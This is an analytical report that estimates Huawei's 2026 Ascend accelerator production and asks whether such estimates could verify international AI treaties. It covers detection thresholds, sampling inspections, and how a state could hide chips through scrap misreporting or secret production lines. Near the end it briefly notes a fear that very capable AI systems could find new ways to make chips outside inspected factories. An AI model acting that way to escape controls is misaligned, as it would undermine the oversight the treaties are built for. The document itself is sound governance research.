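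ByteDance's orders further complicate the comparison. It reportedly planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on Ascend chips in 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend AI* (2025). At $8,500 each, that would buy about 660,000 950PRs, nearly nine tenths of the planned output, and Alibaba and Tencent have placed orders too. ByteDance may receive fewer chips in 2026 if its budget also covers more expensive chips, complete servers or later deliveries.

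Huawei's "AI chip revenue" may also include the servers and networking equipment sold with the chips, and it may leave out accelerators that Huawei keeps for its own cloud. Revenue is still enough to rule out a total that is several times too low, but not to distinguish 1.2 million accelerators from 1.5 million. The average prices implied by those two totals differ by only about a quarter, and the mix of models could explain that.

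### How the forecasts for 2026 have fared

IDC's count of 572,000 accelerators for the first half of 2026 is about twice what Patel and colleagues forecast for the whole year. Their forecast covered only 910Cs with Chinese memory, but they also concluded that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Yet in the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 70 percent as many as in all of 2025. Patel and colleagues were right, but only about memory: China couldn't quickly replace foreign HBM, and even their forecast of 2 million Chinese stacks now looks optimistic. Their total was too low mainly because Huawei also had leftover foreign memory and the 950PR.

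The Substrate's forecast of 590,000 910Cs has the opposite problem. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, those chips would need 5.9 million memory stacks, which fits the newsletter's forecast that CXMT would make about 7 million. CXMT has made far fewer. If Huawei does make 590,000 910Cs, nearly all of them will contain foreign memory.

Bloomberg's figure of 700,000 planned accelerators will almost certainly be too low, since Huawei had shipped 82 percent of that number by the end of June. Its figure of 600,000 for the 910C may still be roughly right, because no published shipment count separates the 910C from other Ascend chips.

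To reach 1.5 million in 2026, Huawei would have to ship 928,000 accelerators in the second half, 62 percent more than in the first. In 2025 it shipped at most about 510,000 in the second half after just over 300,000 in the first, and repeating that growth would bring the 2026 total to about 1.55 million. That is an upper figure, because the estimate for the first half of 2025 was "more than" 300,000. If Huawei shipped 340,000 in that half, the same method gives 1.37 million.

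IDC's market forecast leads to a similar estimate. IDC expects accelerator shipments in China to grow 19 percent in 2026, from about 4 million to 4.8 million, which leaves about 2.75 million for the second half. If Huawei keeps its 28 percent share, its total for the year will be about 1.35 million. Reaching 1.5 million would take a 34 percent share in the second half. That is possible if Nvidia's sales continue to fall, but IDC's forecast covers the whole market and doesn't show how much Huawei can make.

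According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei executive Eric Xu said that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, though he acknowledged that Nvidia's share is difficult to measure. IDC's first-half count of 678,000 Nvidia accelerators contradicts his claim for that period. He could be right about the months since June, because a full-year total of 1.35 million Ascends would mean nearly 780,000 in the second half.

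Huawei may make fewer than 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, because Epoch's forecast includes 320,000 950DTs, whose memory is the least certain part of Huawei's supply. Without them, the total would be 1.18 million. A reasonable range is therefore about 1.2 to 1.5 million, provided that Huawei comes close to its plan for the 950PR.

### The same total from different chips

Epoch AI and the *Wall Street Journal* both give a total of 1.5 million accelerators, but they may differ on which models make it up. Epoch's forecast includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, of which 750,000 are 950PRs. World Journal reports a plan to produce about 750,000 Ascend 950s, without separating the two versions. RTHK (2026), citing two insiders, gives the same number for the 950PR alone. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources may have meant only the 950PR. If they meant both versions, the other 750,000 of the 1.5 million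 accelerators must be older models.

That second reading is possible only if most of the older models are 910Bs. Epoch estimates that enough foreign memory remains for 430,000 910Cs, or about 4.3 million stacks including packaging losses. If that memory were used to make 750,000 accelerators, about 110,000 could be 910Cs and the other 640,000 would have to be 910Bs. The total computing power would then be about 720,000 H100-equivalents instead of 880,000.

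Shipments in the first half fit this second reading better than one might expect. RTHK reported that full shipments of the 950PR would begin only in the second half, so most of the 572,000 accelerators that IDC counted were probably older models. Epoch allows for only 430,000 of those in the whole year. The other 142,000 or more must have been early 950PRs, 910Bs, or accelerators that Huawei had finished in 2025 but not yet shipped. If Huawei shipped no 950PRs before July and had no finished stock, at most about 290,000 of the 572,000 could have been 910Cs before it ran out of the foreign memory in Epoch's estimate. Almost everything it shipped afterwards would then have to be an Ascend 950.

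## Is the remaining range narrow enough to verify an agreement?

Whether the range is narrow enough depends on how large a violation inspectors need to detect. Logic and memory counts together give an estimate of Huawei's output to within a factor of about 1.5 either way, and three independent counts might narrow this to 1.35. With errors that size, outsiders could eventually detect that a country had made twice as many accelerators as an agreement allowed. They would miss 10,000 hidden accelerators, and probably 100,000, which are the quantities that worry the researchers who design verification schemes.

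### What would production monitoring involve?

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI because it could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty's article on chip production would have inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of HBM and logic dies and continue through testing, packaging and assembly, so it would cover all three streams.

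Under the draft treaty, if inspectors can't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they can. The treaty's governing council could also cap yearly production. The cap would let countries replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not build up a surplus that would help them develop superintelligence quickly after leaving the treaty. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet.

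The website If Anyone Builds It has a parallel version of the article with almost identical notes, so that version is not independent support for the proposal.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, recommends tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant logic dies, and inspectors could visit them to check their claimed capacity, audit their inventories and look for unauthorised production. Companies would also document each transfer of components along the supply chain.

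Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a similar system in an appendix and models each measure on one from nuclear arms control. Instruments on the chip-making machines would measure production, inspectors would look for undeclared purchases of materials, and permanent monitors at the gates would check what leaves the factory. Baker presents this system to show that verification is possible, not to recommend it as policy.

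*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND working paper, is mainly about how countries use their chips. But its approach also requires inspectors to establish that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips, which is hard to do without knowing how many exist.

### How many hidden accelerators would matter?

Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. Baker and colleagues set a lower threshold, thousands of high-end chips running for several months, though they add that it may only be practical to check for hundreds of thousands. Scher and Thiergart leave open whether the threshold should be 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

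Scher and Thiergart also point out that the chips needn't be in one place. A project that needs 100,000 H100s could put 5,000 at each of 20 sites, and the two think a state could probably hide all the sites. A government determined to cheat could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30 percent. This is Scher and Thiergart's main reason for counting chips at the factory.

The MIRI treaty would require much finer accounting, because it bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the leading models of 2025 used. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. At the same rate per chip, about 130 H100s would reach it in three months.

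These numbers may also shrink over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. A project that takes 100,000 chips today would then take about 11,000 in two years. The number of chips that inspectors have to find therefore falls every year if the agreement is meant to prevent a fixed level of capability. It may stay the same or rise if the agreement is meant to oversee only the most advanced systems of the day, which Baker and colleagues had in mind when they chose their definition.

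### From accuracy to detection

Suppose an agreement limits a country to L accelerators a year, and an analyst's 90 percent range extends a factor of f above and below the estimate. The analyst has to decide how high the estimate must be before raising an alarm.

1. If the country makes exactly L, there is a 5 percent chance that the estimate comes out above L × f. Setting the alarm at L × f therefore gives a false alarm one year in 20.
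2. If the country makes more than L, the estimate can still come out too low. There is a 5 percent chance that it falls below the true output divided by f.
3. To catch the country 95 percent of the time, the true output divided by f has to be at least as high as the alarm level.

The smallest output that the test reliably catches is therefore

**T = L × f²**

A country that makes L × f accelerators has a 50% chance of escaping detection. The table applies this rule to a limit of 1.5 million accelerators a year, which is Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026.

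| Range either way | Excess caught half the time | Excess caught 95% of the time | Extra accelerators at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 (logic and memory counts for Huawei) | 54% | 137% | 2.1 million |
| 1.35 (three independent counts) | 35% | 82% | 1.2 million |
| 1.1 | 10% | 21% | 315,000 |
| 1.03 | 3% | 6% | 90,000 |
| 1.003 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 9,000 |

Where to set the alarm depends partly on what a false one would lead to. If an alarm leads to sanctions, a false one every 20 years may be too many. If false alarms were limited to 1 percent of years, an estimate good to a factor of 1.35 would reliably catch only a country that had more than doubled its permitted output. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with milder responses to ambiguous evidence, such as a request for clarification or a focused investigation. If an alarm only triggered an inspection, the parties might accept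 a false one in 20 percent of years. The same estimate would then catch a 36 percent excess 80 percent of the time.

Repeating the test every year helps less than it would if each year's error were independent, because an analyst who misjudges SMIC's yield this year will probably misjudge it next year too. With independent errors, a country with an even chance of escaping detection each year would escape three years in a row only one time in eight.

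The rule also assumes that the analyst's range reflects the real uncertainty. Epoch AI's estimates for American companies suggest that it may not, since Amazon's announced total for Trainium2 was well below the bottom of Epoch's range.

The next table shows how accurate an estimate would have to be to catch each proposal's violation 95 percent of the time. It counts each high-end chip as one H100 and compares the violation with a yearly output of 880,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch's forecast for Huawei in 2026.

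| Proposal | Size of violation | Share of the year's output | Accuracy needed, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | About 130 H100s for three months | 0.015% | 0.007% |
| Scher and Thiergart | 1,000 to 100,000 H100s | 0.1–11% | 0.06–5.5% |
| Baker | 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year | 1.1–11% | 0.6–5.5% |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips for several months (5,000 here) | 0.6% | 0.3% |
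| Baker and colleagues, higher threshold | Hundreds of thousands of chips (200,000 here) | 23% | 11% |

No outside estimate of Ascend output is close to any of these. Even Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's B300 sales, which draws on company accounts, is accurate only to within about 20 percent.

### Checking a yearly cap

A production cap is the easiest rule to check from outside, because a violation large enough to matter may require many extra accelerators. But even large violations could go undetected, since an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.35 would miss a 35 percent excess half the time and an 80 percent excess in at least one year in 20. A country that exceeded its cap by 80 percent every year would soon have hidden accelerators equal to four fifths of the permitted number.

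The parties could allow for this by setting the cap well below the level that worries them. If they think 2 million accelerators a year would be dangerous, they could set the cap at 1 million. The rule then requires f² to be no more than 2, so an estimate good to a factor of 1.41 would be enough. Three independent counts might be that accurate, but the current estimates for Huawei aren't. The lower cap would also make honest countries give up half of the accelerators that the parties consider safe.

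The cap would also have to limit computing power, not just the number of units. The same dies, memory stacks and packages can make mixes of Ascends whose total computing power differs by almost a quarter, and a new model could change the total much more.

Outside estimates could also test the first declaration under an agreement, when each country lists the accelerators it already has. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be harder than tracking new chips, because millions already exist and there is no central record of them. With an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.35, the test would catch a country 95 percent of the time only if it left at least 45 percent of its accelerators off the list. This is weak protection, but an inspector who had only the country's own list could not detect omissions at all.

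### Finding an undeclared production line

A secret production line can be much smaller than the errors in an estimate of the whole industry. Suppose SMIC, or an undeclared factory, starts 1,000 extra wafers a month. That is about 2 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025, which Patel and colleagues estimated at 45,000 wafers a month, and other estimates differ by far more than that. At the defect density in Epoch's phone-chip example and a packaging yield of 80 percent, the extra wafers would be enough for about 67,000 Ascend 910Cs a year (roughly 54,000 H100-equivalents of computing power) or 230,000 Ascend 950PRs (roughly 115,000 H100-equivalents).

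For the 910C, memory would be harder to hide than logic dies. The 67,000 accelerators would need about 670,000 HBM stacks. At the yields Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT, making them would take about 3,700 memory wafers a month, nearly four times the number of logic wafers. But the 950PR probably needs no HBM, so a country that wanted to cheat would do better to make that model.

Comparing the output estimates from logic dies, memory stacks and packaging capacity wouldn't expose a secret production line this small, because the estimates disagree noticeably only when a secret supply is nearly as large as the known one.

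Finding a line like this would depend on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and purchasing records. Baker's history of nuclear inspections supports this. The original inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on facilities that countries had declared and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Baker examined four countries where the agency investigated secret facilities. It acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq it used special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War.

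Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about chips because they think a secret supply chain would be very hard to build. One reason is that inspectors can track critical machines, especially the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits and that only the Dutch company ASML makes. This works well for TSMC but less well for China, where SMIC makes its 7 nm dies with older lithography machines and, according to CSIS, has mainly been short of etching and deposition tools. To detect a hidden Chinese production line, inspectors would also have to track those tools, including those that Chinese companies now make.

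### Accounting for every chip

The MIRI treaty would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under monitoring. That is about 20 Ascend 910Cs or 32 Ascend 950s. Each country would register its clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

Scher and colleagues chose a registration threshold of 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many, since 16 cost around $500,000 in 2025. They accept that clusters this small will be hard to find. They think that inspectors can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but that it is unclear whether they could find those with 1,000. Even a complete register would leave a gap, because the draft treaty also bans further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations, and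 16 H100s, too few to require registration, would reach that in 73 days at Scher and colleagues' rate.

Estimates based on wafers, memory and packaging are too imprecise to detect 16 H100s, which equal about 0.002 percent of Huawei's yearly output. Inspectors would need to count the accelerators directly, using a number on each one that they could check again later.

Once a reliable register exists, checking it takes surprisingly little work. If M accelerators out of N are missing, and inspectors pick registered ones at random and ask to see them, the number they have to check is

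**n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M ÷ N)**

where p is the chance of finding at least one missing accelerator. Baker uses this formula with p set at 90 percent. For a register of 1.5 million, inspectors would have to check about 345 accelerators to find out that 10,000 were missing, or 3,450 to find out that 1,000 were.

Inspectors can only ask to see accelerators that are on the register, so one that left the factory without a number will never come up in the sample, however many they check. The completeness of the register therefore depends on an accurate count at the factory.

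### Cheating that keeps the numbers consistent

Suppose Huawei makes 1 million 910Cs and wants to hide 100,000. If it leaves the dies, memory and packages for those 100,000 out of its declaration, every total falls by 10 percent. The declared parts still come to two dies and eight stacks per package, and they are still consistent with the same packaging yield. An inspector who only compares the declared totals with each other will find nothing wrong.

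Comparing records of logic dies, memory stacks and packaging makes cheating harder. If Huawei hid only the packages, the records would show more dies and stacks than the declared packages used, so it would have to get false records from the logic, memory and packaging factories. More people would then know about the cheating and could report it. This protection is weaker where one government has influence over all three factories.

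A factory can also hide good parts by reporting them as scrap. Suppose SMIC starts 3,000 wafers a month for the 910C and 40 percent of the dies work. It gets about 1.1 million good dies a year, enough for 440,000 accelerators at a packaging yield of 80 percent. If it declares a yield of 30 percent, a quarter of the good dies, enough for 110,000 accelerators, disappear from the records. Outsiders would have no reason to object, because published estimates of SMIC's yield range from 20 to 40 percent.

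A smaller violation needs very little misreporting. Ten thousand 910Cs take 25,000 good dies, which the factory could hide by reporting a yield of 39.1 percent on this line instead of 40 percent. The 100,000 memory stacks they need would be less than 1 percent of China's stock of foreign HBM.

The factory might be able to understate its output without lying. In the earlier binning example, switching off one faulty core doubled the number of usable dies, so a company that declared only the flawless dies as good would report a true number but leave out half the dies it could put into accelerators.

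The MIRI draft could prevent this for finished chips by counting broken and defective AI chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction, and by banning anyone from salvaging their parts without permission. Applying the same rule to dies and memory stacks would prevent it for them too, although factories would have to keep and account for a great deal of scrap.

The draft's articles on registering clusters and monitoring production also don't explicitly require countries to declare dies and stacks already in storage. Epoch estimates that Huawei has enough leftover foreign HBM for 280,000 910Cs. That stock could supply a larger violation than the 100,000 chips at the top of Baker's range, without any new memory production.

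### What would access to the factories add?

The table uses the earlier example of a logic count, which was accurate to within a factor of 2.4 either way, to show how much each kind of record would help. Each row adds one more piece of information and assumes the records are correct.

| What inspectors know | Remaining range, either way | Excess they would catch 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only outside estimates | 2.4 | about 470% |
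| Wafers started for each product | 1.63 | about 165% |
| Die test results as well | 1.13 | 29% |
| Packaging test results as well | 1.03 | 6% |

The last source of error is the number of dies on each wafer, which inspectors could count. The estimate would then be as accurate as the records.

Wafer-start records help a lot because they replace the most uncertain input, the share of SMIC's wafers that carry Ascend dies. But the yield would still be unknown, and that uncertainty alone is large enough that inspectors could detect only large violations. Inspectors who could see only one set of records should therefore ask for the number of packages that pass their final test. Using that count requires no assumptions about wafer starts, Ascend's share of them or yield, and it includes accelerators built with stored or smuggled parts.

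Numbering HBM stacks would also help. If inspectors recorded each stack's number when it left the memory factory and again when a packager mounted it, they could see which stacks had gone missing in between. They could also trace stacks from a declared stock. The numbers wouldn't reveal an undeclared stock or help with accelerators that use other memory.

Since a cheating country could falsify any of these records, inspectors would also need physical checks. Each 910C wafer has 77 dies, so inspectors could require the factory to account for all of them, either as parts it shipped or as scrap they can examine. If the factory reported good dies as scrap and kept them, inspectors would find fewer scrapped dies than it reported.

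Sampling would keep the work manageable here too. To get 25,000 good dies, the factory in the example would have to take every good die from about 810 of the 36,000 wafers it starts in a year, or a few dies from each of a larger number. Inspectors who checked all the dies from 100 randomly chosen wafers would have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the 810. They would need a complete list of wafers, which is why Baker's instruments on the machines matter. The factory would also have to store its scrap long enough for inspectors to examine it. Baker suggests a similar minimum holding period for finished chips at storage sites.

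Factory exits would be harder to monitor than in nuclear arms control. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles and let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving certain plants that were large enough to carry one. An accelerator package fits in a hand, so exit monitors might catch a truckload but would do little to stop employees from carrying out a few dies at a time.

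### What would the factories give away?

These records contain some of the industry's most valuable commercial information. Die yield shows roughly what each chip costs to make, which could help a customer negotiate a lower price or a competitor decide how far to undercut. Wafer starts by product would show how SMIC or TSMC divides its capacity among its customers, and HBM serial numbers would show how much memory each accelerator designer buys. Packaging line counts would reveal sales weeks before they happen, so anyone who had Nvidia's counts could estimate its revenue before the company announced it, and trade its shares.

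Huawei would also have a security reason to refuse. Accurate records would show the American government which part to restrict next, so China would probably want some limit on export controls in return.

Baker thinks countries can manage secrecy problems of this kind because they have done so before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and countries have accepted cameras near secret centrifuge designs. Under New START, a later American–Russian treaty, a soft cover over the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design.

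Computers could do something similar for factory records. Baker and colleagues describe secure machines, trusted by both sides, that could take in confidential data and release only a short result, such as whether a test had passed. They designed these mainly to check AI models and training runs, but a machine could also add up wafers, dies, scrap and packages and report only whether the totals match. The technology is not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that many of these methods could be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Even a secure machine would approve false records if their totals matched.

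### Is production monitoring realistic?

Scher and colleagues consider the AI chip supply chain easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret because TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic dies and two or three companies dominate HBM. Huawei's supply chain is only partly this concentrated. SMIC has no Chinese rival in 7 nm logic, but several companies could be packaging Ascend chips, and others are trying to start making HBM.

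Scher and colleagues also argue that monitoring would have little effect on other products, because inspectors could recognise AI chips by features such as their large HBM capacity and specialised computing circuits. Inspectors who relied on HBM capacity could miss the 950PR. Die size is more useful, since a 950's die is about three times as large as that of Huawei's phone processor.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than secrecy, at least on Baker's rough figures. He expects inspections of chips and data centres to cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less, relative to the world economy. For scale, the IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. His estimate assumes inspectors can measure a factory's output without stopping production, and he warns that costs could be much higher if they can't.

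The people who propose verification also have doubts about it. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They mention limits on hardware manufacturing only as a costly way to gain time if countries need longer to prepare defences against advanced AI. Scher and Thiergart assume a cheating state would be willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks, and they have low confidence in most of their own feasibility estimates. They also fear that very capable AI systems could find new ways to make advanced chips outside the inspected factories.

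Another possibility is to build the controls into the chips, so that they report their location or will not run without a licence. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five more years to develop. Countries would still have to monitor production to make sure every chip had them.

If monitoring proves impossible, Scher and colleagues would ban all production of new AI chips. Inspectors would no longer have to judge whether output was slightly above a limit, but they would still have to check that factories making phone processors weren't also making AI chips. From outside, this would be no easier than finding a secret line. The 3,000 wafers a month in the scrap example are about 7 percent of 45,000, which is too small a difference to detect with any outside estimate of SMIC's production.
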